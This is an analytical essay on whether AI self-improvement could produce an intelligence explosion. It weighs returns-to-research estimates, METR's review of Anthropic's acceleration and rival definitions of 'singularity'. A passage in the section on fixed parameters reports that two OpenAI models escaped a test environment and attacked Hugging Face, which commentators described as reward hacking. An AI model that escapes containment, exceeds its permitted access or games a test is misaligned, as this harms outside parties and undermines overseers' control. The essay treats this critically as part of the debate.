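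The equation also leaves out data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after companies automate AI research, since automated researchers would still lack data from the real world. The equation leaves out people too, although they were still directing AI research in 2026 and companies were buying more computers every year. Human work and added computers can improve AI quickly without any feedback loop, so much of the recent evidence is hard to interpret.

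### Felten on infinity and chess

At the start of 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote a series of sceptical blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, he argued that the growth rate of machine intelligence will never become infinite. In the second, he took this to rule out growth faster than exponential, and pointed out that exponential growth doesn't have to feel like an explosion. A savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. Computing power, he wrote, had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, which mattered a great deal but did not change the basic nature of human life.

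Felten was right that A cannot become infinite, but growth can be faster than exponential for a while and then stop. If the curve for r = 1.5 runs for 18 months before it meets some physical limit, A will reach 16, compared with 4.5 on the exponential curve.

Felten's chess example is a more serious objection. Chess skill is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent. The best programs had gained points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines followed the same pattern. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to its logarithm, intelligence after time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. He found such diminishing returns "very plausible", though he claimed only that Good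 was not justified in calling an explosion unquestionable.

The example depends on the scale used to measure progress, however. A lead of 400 Elo points makes the odds of winning about ten to one, and a lead of 800 makes them about a hundred to one. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore improves exponentially when measured by its odds of beating an old version of itself. Both scales are valid, but nobody knows which of them, if either, tracks the ability to design better AI.

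### Naam's 70 percent

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify diminishing returns in February 2014. In a passage that opens SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), he explains that people assumed he expected a singularity because he wrote fiction about brain implants and uploaded minds and taught at Singularity University. He thought there were good reasons to believe that none was imminent.

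Naam drew one reason from computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still found it hard to simulate molecules, because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need computation proportional to N², the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

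The 70 percent comes from a square root. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and it can solve a problem of difficulty 2. If designing a mind of intelligence x has difficulty x², the best mind the AI can design has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 percent of the AI's own.

But this calculation is inconsistent. By the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 can solve only problems of difficulty 1, yet designing the AI it has supposedly built was a problem of difficulty 4. If the team can solve a problem of difficulty 4, an AI twice as able can solve one of difficulty 8. It can therefore design a successor with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, which is 41 percent higher than its own.

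In a follow-up post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", Naam started from a mind of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2, which avoids the problem. He reported that a reader had put several kinds of difficulty into a spreadsheet and that almost every kind worse than linear led to convergence. Under the square rule, for example, each mind's intelligence is twice the square root of its maker's, so the series goes 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards a limit of 4. Intelligence doesn't run away in this case, but the process still produces a machine almost four times as able as the team that started it.

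Even that ceiling depends on every generation starting from scratch with the same amount of time. Suppose instead that each AI builds on its predecessor's work. Reaching level A takes A² units of work in total, so each small step upwards takes an amount of work proportional to A. An AI at level A also works at a speed proportional to A, so steps of equal size take equal time, and ability rises by the same amount every year without limit. This is r = 0 in the growth equation, where progress is much slower than in an explosion but the machines do not get worse.

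### Gwern's objections

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, could not work out what model Naam had in mind. Gwern argued that it makes no sense for an AI to produce a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, because it can easily copy itself and get one that is 100 percent as intelligent. Gwern also noted that Naam's follow-up gives each generation a fixed amount of computation, though an AI could try to get more if it needed it, as people did when they built supercomputers and data centres.

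Gwern mainly objects to the use of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Its most discouraging results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, can take an enormous amount of work. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. AlphaFold later largely solved protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a very hard problem.

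Small advantages can also add up. By Gwern's figures, the best chess program of 2016 would take about 94 percent of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. Brains show diminishing returns too. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and is not 113 times as good at most things, but humans, unlike cats, have changed the planet.

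These are good reasons to think that a machine could be far more powerful than people even if each improvement is harder than the last. They are much weaker evidence that it would arrive suddenly. Buying more computers takes money and time, and if each doubling of ability needs a much larger data centre, progress depends on how fast companies can build data centres. Gwern answered that Good and Vinge never required improvement to go on forever, only to end far above the human level. That is true, but Good also predicted an "explosion", which implies speed, and Naam was disputing the speed.

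In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, another novelist, Hertling (2014), praised Naam's posts and offered a "slight rebuttal". He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several unknown quantities. The comparison suits r because neither Naam nor Gwern had an estimate for it.

### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that people will build general AI and disputed only the growth that defenders of the singularity hypothesis expect afterwards. He took the hypothesis to mean sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gave five reasons to doubt it, none of which implies that such growth is physically impossible.

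In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time, yet it has grown a thousandfold just before the end of month 18, when the formula gives infinity. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations do not supply it. He is right that growth as fast as Bostrom's needs such evidence. A more modest claim, such as a tenfold improvement over a few years followed by a slowdown, would need less, but Thorstad would not count that as a singularity.

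Another reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues (2020) found that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more people and money into improving them. Chollet makes a looser version of the same point when he claims that science advances linearly while its resources grow exponentially.

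Thorstad adds that replacing people with machines would not help, because the easy discoveries are running out whoever does the research. This is a strong argument against anyone who expects research to stay equally easy, but it does not show that r is below 1. The chip figures suggest the opposite. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they went through about 21 doublings in that period, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort was therefore enough for about five doublings of chip capacity. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the research effort, effort would have grown five times as fast as was needed to keep chips improving at that rate, and progress would have exploded, with r at about 1.8.

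That did not happen, because better chips did not do the research. If chips do start doing research, one with twice as many transistors may be much less than twice as good at it, so Thorstad's point about measurement applies. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

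Whether growth counts as linear depends on the units, as it did with Felten's chess programs. Still, Thorstad can fairly ask defenders to name the units in which intelligence has grown exponentially, and to explain why growth in those units should bring proportional growth in the ability to design AI. Falling research productivity and weak returns to computing power weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more together than separately, because each improvement then takes more research and brings a smaller gain.

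Thorstad's two remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic limits Yudkowsky's fast-thinking researchers. But research at ten times the normal speed would fit a decade of progress into a year, so this bottleneck still allows a very large change. As for physical limits, the transistors on the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. But those limits apply to only one way of building computers. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly allows far more thought per unit of energy than existing chips deliver.

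Thorstad also thought that Chalmers had chosen the most favourable moment in history for his example. Alan Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Doubters can accept that a small gain in design ability brought large rewards in the 1940s but deny that it will do so after many rounds of self-improvement, since the example provides no evidence about those later rounds.

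### Estimates of the returns exponent

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, published a model of what would happen if AI took over improving AI software while the supply of computers stayed the same. They estimated how many times software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. Their middle value was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

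This ratio is not the same as r in the growth equation, but it is above 1 exactly when r is. If doubling the effort doubles the speed of research, a ratio of q corresponds to r = 2 − 1/q.

| Doublings of software per doubling of effort | r in the growth equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | Each year's gain is smaller than the last |
| 1.2 | About 1.2 | Doublings gradually get shorter |
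| 3.6 | About 1.7 | Doublings get shorter very quickly |

The range covers almost every position in the debate, from a feedback loop that dies out to an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. It is wide because the number of researchers, the number of computers and the quality of software all rose together over the history of AI, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from any one of them.

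The conversion also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that the number of top human researchers driving the biggest innovations may be only in "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. A million copies would get far less than a million times as much done as one copy if most of them had the same ideas or were waiting for the same computers.

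Estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress had required more resources than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In September 2026, Naam calculated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Tom Cunningham and colleagues similarly called the feedback "not currently strong enough" that month.

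Naam estimates the strength of the present self-improvement loop at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. At 0.2, each gain produces another a fifth as large, so the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ..., or 1.25 times the original gain. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a separate case, in which self-improvement multiplies the speed of progress without making it explode. Naam expects AI to become superhuman at work that computers can check, such as formal mathematics, but he doubts that this will turn into a runaway in every field without a major conceptual breakthrough.

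### Task lengths and Claude's share of the research

Measurements of AI progress are easier to find than direct measurements of whether each gain makes the next one easier. The best-known series on progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's figures of January 2026 showed this length doubling every 89 days since 2024, but roughly every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

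An exponent above 1 would shorten the doubling times, but so would companies spending much more on training or concentrating on the kind of programming tasks that METR uses. The series is not evidence for any one of these causes over the others.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development. In September 2026 it reported that its model Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research in February and 26 percent in August, though it used its own models for the rating. The same month, it said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Both findings can be true, because an AI may take over the easier parts of research first, or lead a project that people could have finished almost as quickly.

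Naam pointed out that Claude helped with more than 90 percent of the research tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none entirely on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the history of the company's work from people writing code by hand to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, and dates the final stage, "closing the loop", to "20XX?".

Naam cited figures from OpenAI, whose models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on three-hour coding tasks. So a model's score on tidy test problems may greatly overstate how much research it can do alone. Naam acknowledged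 that the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this gap to close. In remarks quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later. In both fields, a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He adds that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. The extra ideas would be less useful if they all had to wait for the same computers to test them, and testing an idea on a very large model takes much longer than checking a proof.

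### METR's visit to Anthropic

The most informative evidence appeared on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had let a small METR team spend 11 weeks examining its internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

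METR was confident that computing power for training had not started to grow faster, which would rule out the most obvious cause of the acceleration other than AI. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If both figures are right, AI was adding about 0.7 to a normal pace of 1, and everything else about 0.2.

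There are good reasons to be cautious about the estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the data concerns tasks with clear answers. The scores come from Anthropic's own index rather than the better-known public one, and a company may learn to do well on the tests it watches most closely. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast.

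Outsiders cannot check most of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. The team adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This is much weaker evidence than the test scores. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have judging their own productivity. In a METR trial the year before, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

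Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain in productivity could coincide with progress at only 1.7 times the old pace if AI sped up slightly less than half of the work by a factor of 12 and did not speed up the rest. An infinitely fast AI doing the same work would raise the pace only to about 1.8 times the old one. Further acceleration would require AI to take over more kinds of work, as Anthropic's figures suggest it was starting to do. METR did not see evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too.

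The report weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign of faster progress, because he had only public models to go on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation uses about one year of data from one company, which is very little for forecasting a curve whose shape is the main point in dispute.

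METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Telling fast progress from a loop

A trend can speed up without any feedback. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8 in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster without either company needing to speed up.

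For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. On a chart, this looks like an exponent above 1. An average of test scores can behave the same way if it combines skills that improve at different speeds.

A feedback loop can also exist without progress continuing to accelerate. Suppose AI assistants double the pace of research once and then add nothing more. Doublings of ability that used to take eight months would then each take four. With r = 1.5, each doubling would take less time than the last. METR's finding fits either pattern, because a single change of pace cannot show whether another will follow, so whether r is above 1 remains unknown. If AI did cause most of that change, the loop is real, and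 Chollet was wrong to treat AI as unimportant to AI design.

A company could test whether better AI speeds up research by randomly dividing its projects between teams using its newest model and teams using last year's, giving both the same computers, and comparing what they achieve. Repeating this with each new model would show whether better AI keeps making research faster and by how much. Companies could also report how much software improves when the amount of computing is held constant, and how many people and AI systems work on it. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate something close to this from much poorer records. Outside testers could also score unreleased models on tests that the companies had not seen.

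Anthropic already has some of this information. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

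## Whether the word still tells one claim from another

While METR and others were trying to measure whether AI speeds up its own development, several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had already begun. Their statements are a test of the complaint that the word covers too many claims. If "singularity" has one meaning, people who agree about the facts should also agree about whether a singularity has started.

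### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He thought people were close to building superintelligence, although the world was so far much less strange than he would have expected.

Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* reproduces much of Altman's essay, including a timetable. Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also said that existing AI tools were helping people build better ones, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human help.

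In July 2026 Altman dropped these qualifications. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast Relentless, and called this "the moment". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quotes him saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss such a moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

Others used the word that year, but not for the same thing:

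- Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes the reason he gave in the summer, that AI is "already superhuman at many things".
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal and not the event itself.
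- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Clark meant the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up.
- Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

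Two other executives avoided the word. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". He had said in March that general AI had effectively arrived, but the two statements are consistent because general AI is only the starting point of the explosion argument. These examples also show that people with a commercial interest in AI do not always announce a singularity.

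Altman had not defined the word, so journalists did. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained it as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* explained it as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict how the technology will advance. All three were covering the same remark, but checking it would require records of how AI companies do their research under the first definition, comparisons of machines with people under the second, and the track record of forecasters under the third.

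### Altman's single curve

In his 2025 essay, Altman offers a reply to anyone who sees no singularity: "From a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit." TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* notes that he tried hard to present progress as a gentle curve rather than a rapid acceleration. He described people as climbing "the long arc of exponential technological progress", on which each wonder soon becomes routine. On this view, there is no single tipping point for critics to find.

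Nick Bostrom used a similar comparison when reporters asked him about Altman's remark. Someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing when crossing its event horizon but can never come back. A change could likewise be irreversible and still feel ordinary to the people living through it. This fairly answers anyone who expects a singularity to be obvious, but Altman gave no way to work out where his event horizon is.

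The defence also leaves no way to date a singularity. Kurzweil conceded to his critics that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so if AI progress is one smooth exponential, its shape cannot show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than 1975. Altman's own dates are hard to reconcile. He said in June 2025 that people were already past the event horizon, yet he called July 2026 "the moment". A casual remark on a podcast should not count for much, but this one conflicts with the claim that the singularity happens gradually.

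Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that on Altman's version, people could treat each new thing AI learns to do as another sign that the transformation has arrived. An uneventful year would not count against Altman's version either, because he expects daily life to go on seeming normal. The dated predictions in his essay are more informative because they could fail. The one for 2026 has held up well. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. They addressed more than 370 open problems, though mathematicians still have to check many of them. But a prediction such as "AI will find new mathematics in 2026" is just as clear without the word "singularity".

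Mowshowitz accepted that AI was taking off but objected to the word "gentle". Altman had reassured his readers that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people also did those things in 1000 BCE, so this was a very low bar for a world that is "not wildly different". He also doubted that people could adapt as they had to earlier inventions, because a superintelligence could do both the old jobs and the new ones. The two men expect much the same technology and disagree mostly about whether the outcome will be good, so the word "singularity" does not separate their positions.

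### Fixed parameters and a break-in

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, technology researchers at the University of Sydney, reject Altman's claim on technical grounds in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they attribute to Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They argue that current systems do neither. Once engineers have trained a language model, its parameters stay fixed, so it learns nothing from the work it does. To make it more intelligent, people have to start another training run with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a lot of energy.

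Riemer and Peter are right about how the models work, but Good's loop requires only a machine that can design a better one, not one that changes itself. A model whose own parameters never change could still write the program that trains its successor, and Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write some of the code around them. Their better point is that people start and direct every round. Axios likewise notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers. That was true in 2026, but it depends on how companies organise their work, which could change.

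Bostrom drew a milder conclusion from the same weakness. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought AI still could not keep learning. He compared using it to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Such a recruit would struggle with a months-long research project, which would slow self-improvement without making it impossible.

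Riemer and Peter also repeat Kelly's objection that the intelligence of people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. Even if that is true, a machine could still be better than people at designing AI. Their claim that the word "singularity" has a precise meaning is doubtful as well, because Vinge thought biologists might bring about the singularity by improving human brains, without any self-improving machine.

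Days before Altman's podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on a test of hacking skills. Much of the argument that summer was about this attack. James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, agreed with Altman that the singularity had begun and said the attack showed that AI had "slipped from our control".

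Several people disputed what the incident showed. According to Shivam, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence called it reward hacking, meaning the models found an unintended way to score well. They never stopped pursuing the goal people had given them. Jon Crowcroft, also at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment had simply not been secure. The industry analyst Brian Jackson said that in a real singularity, AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas OpenAI had been able to shut these models down.

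This matters for security, but it has little to do with Good's version of the singularity, because Good treated obedience as a separate question. A perfectly obedient machine could set off an intelligence explosion, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did not design a better AI. Barrat's evidence therefore does not support Good's claim, and Jackson's reply does not refute it.

Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, so he went through several definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off and mostly choose not to out of greed. He added that people have not merged with AI through brain implants and can still see some way into the future. He doubted that there would ever be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity, and thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the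 safer word. It is safer partly because it leaves open how soon the singularity would come.

Some people used the word for a change in ordinary life. Katherine Dee believed that the singularity had already happened, and the writer Freddie deBoer answered her essay in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*. He pointed to infant mortality in the United States, much as Nordmann had compared his life with his grandmother's. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and just under 6 today. The rate fell by 80 deaths per 1,000 births in the seventy years to 1970, and has fallen by about 14 since. The two declines are almost equally fast in percentage terms, but neither scale shows acceleration. This is a good objection to Dee, and to anyone who thinks AI has already transformed human life. It doesn't show whether research is speeding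 up inside AI companies, which could happen years before it affects the death rate.

### Four definitions and one set of facts

By late 2026 there was broad agreement on some basic facts. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work at AI companies, and METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, Shivam reports, its model Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast, compared with about four times for a skilled human. In another experiment, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and closed 23 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while Claude agents closed 97 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models were still much worse at choosing goals.

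The table applies four definitions to these facts. Altman never stated one, so his row follows his 2025 essay.

| Definition | What it requires | The position in late 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity designs better machines, which design better ones still | AI beats people at some design tasks and fails at others | No |
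| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence exists, and people have to discard their old models of the world | AI is superhuman in some fields, and many old models still work | Probably not |
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 | Nobody has done so | No |
| Altman | AI improves along a smooth curve and helps people build better AI | AI is improving and helps with the research | Yes |

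The answers differ although the facts are the same in every row. Altman requires only that a process has started, Kurzweil requires a result, and Good requires a certain kind of machine. Some of the disagreement between Altman and his critics is therefore about what the word means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong objection if Altman meant Good's explosion, but his two statements are compatible if he meant the gradual process in his essay.

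The answer in Good's row could also change without any new facts about AI. If the loop can start with a machine that is skilled only at building AI, as Yudkowsky thought, the answer becomes "unknown", because nobody has shown whether each gain brings the next one sooner.

Vinge's row is the least certain. He allowed that a network of computers and its users might together count as superhuman, and a defender could say that a mathematician with OpenAI's unreleased model already does. But Vinge also expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and Live Science quotes his prediction that its trigger would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Altman's singularity is almost the reverse, since he announced it a year in advance and it proceeds slowly enough for people to get used to it. Clark cited Vinge but took from him only the idea that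 people would struggle to keep up. This is a much weaker condition than having to abandon one's picture of the world, because scientists struggled to keep up with their own fields long before 2026.

Good's explosion and Kurzweil's merger could also happen separately. Suppose that in 2030 an obedient AI designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and within a year the latest AI far surpasses everyone at everything, but nobody has a brain implant. Good's explosion would have happened without Kurzweil's merger. Suppose instead that AI stops improving at about the human level, and people use implants to connect themselves to it over the following decades. Something like Kurzweil's merger would then be under way, with no explosion. A headline announcing "the singularity" would fit both cases equally well, so readers couldn't tell from it which had happened.

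### Narrower terms

The Collisons had evidence for their claim in Stripe's letter. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporated through one of Stripe's services more than doubled, and that its typical new customer in 2026 earned 50 percent more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. An analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that one-person firms had increased by 20 percent since 2025, while the number of larger new firms had hardly changed. The institute attributes this to AI agents letting one person do work that used to need employees. Unlike the statement that "the world has entered the singularity," this explanation names a mechanism and predicts that one-person firms will multiply faster than ten-person firms.

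People who study AI progress now mostly use such narrower terms. The three most common differ in how much they explain, judged by whether each refers to an event, a mechanism or a distinctive prediction.

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, from hours or days to decades. A claim that a takeoff will last a given time is therefore a prediction about a specific event, although it doesn't specify a mechanism. But people have begun to use the term as loosely as "singularity". By Bostrom's definition, a takeoff cannot start until a machine reaches human ability. Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, although, as Mowshowitz noted, only some people thought OpenAI's best model at the time was general AI.

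"Automated AI research" distinguishes claims better. It names the mechanism Good had in mind, machines replacing people in the design of machines, and companies can measure how much of the work people still do. Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, although Shivam makes a similar case for that term, writing that "either a system is doing this, or it isn't". Altman spoke of a larval version and Bostrom of first stirrings, and the definition in Axios requires only "minimal human guidance", which people could interpret in many ways. A company could set a clearer threshold by letting an AI develop one complete new model, with no person choosing an experiment or editing the code, and then testing whether the new model is better at developing models than the old one. Several successes in a row would be much stronger evidence than one.

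Terms like "automated AI research" are also more useful to governments than "singularity". If a law took effect "when the singularity begins", a court would have to decide whether that meant the event described by Altman, Good or Kurzweil. In July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated AI research begins to compound too quickly for institutions to keep up. Officials could at least begin to write a rule about that by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.

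"A sustained twofold acceleration" is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic used this standard in September, and METR's later estimate of 1.9 puts the company close to meeting it. The standard still needs an agreed starting date, measure of progress and minimum duration. It also doesn't specify what causes the acceleration, and a single doubling of the pace would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

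Shivam reports that the gap between Anthropic's releases of new top models shrank from 444 days to 186, then to 73, and averaged about 60 days in 2026. Anyone can verify these dates, but they may be a poor measure of how fast the models are improving. Companies decide for themselves what counts as a new model, so more frequent releases may contain smaller improvements.

### What Vinge's version adds

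None of these narrower terms covers Vinge's limit on prediction, because they describe what machines do or how fast they improve, while his claim is about how much people can foresee. Magnus (2026), in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, complains that people use "singularity" to mean general AI, superintelligence, or "the day AI gets really good", when the idea is "a claim about us". A new record on an AI test is not direct evidence for such a claim.

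The comparison with physics suits this version best. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that a singularity in physics is a place where the equations that normally describe space and time stop making sense. Vinge may not have meant the analogy strictly, but he similarly argued that the rules people use to reason about the future would stop working. This could happen whether progress was fast or slow.

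Mathematics in October 2026 offers a small example of what he may have had in mind. Experts expected to need months or even years to work through the proofs OpenAI released in one day, and some wondered whether there was any point in continuing their own work. They could not have said a year earlier which problems would remain open, but once the papers were out they could say what each one claimed to prove and how to check it. For Vinge's stronger claim to hold, there would have to be work that people could not follow even with plenty of time and a good explanation. Hanson argued in 1998 that there might be no such work.

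Forecasting offers a way to test Vinge's claim. Suppose forecasters give probabilities every year for events twelve months away, and each forecast receives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters who say 90 percent and are right nine times out of ten have an average penalty of 0.09, while those who know nothing and always say 50 percent have a penalty of 0.25. If Vinge was right, penalties should rise towards 0.25 on questions that depend on what superhuman machines do, such as which diseases will be curable, but stay low on others, such as the times of the tides.

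The organisers would have to keep the questions equally difficult from year to year, which is hard when the world is changing. A war could also make forecasts worse, though probably in different fields. Even so, such a rise would be evidence for Vinge's version that neither a count of automated research tasks nor a twofold acceleration could provide. Researchers could describe it without the word "singularity", for instance as a shrinking forecast horizon, but they would be testing an idea that none of the newer terms expresses.
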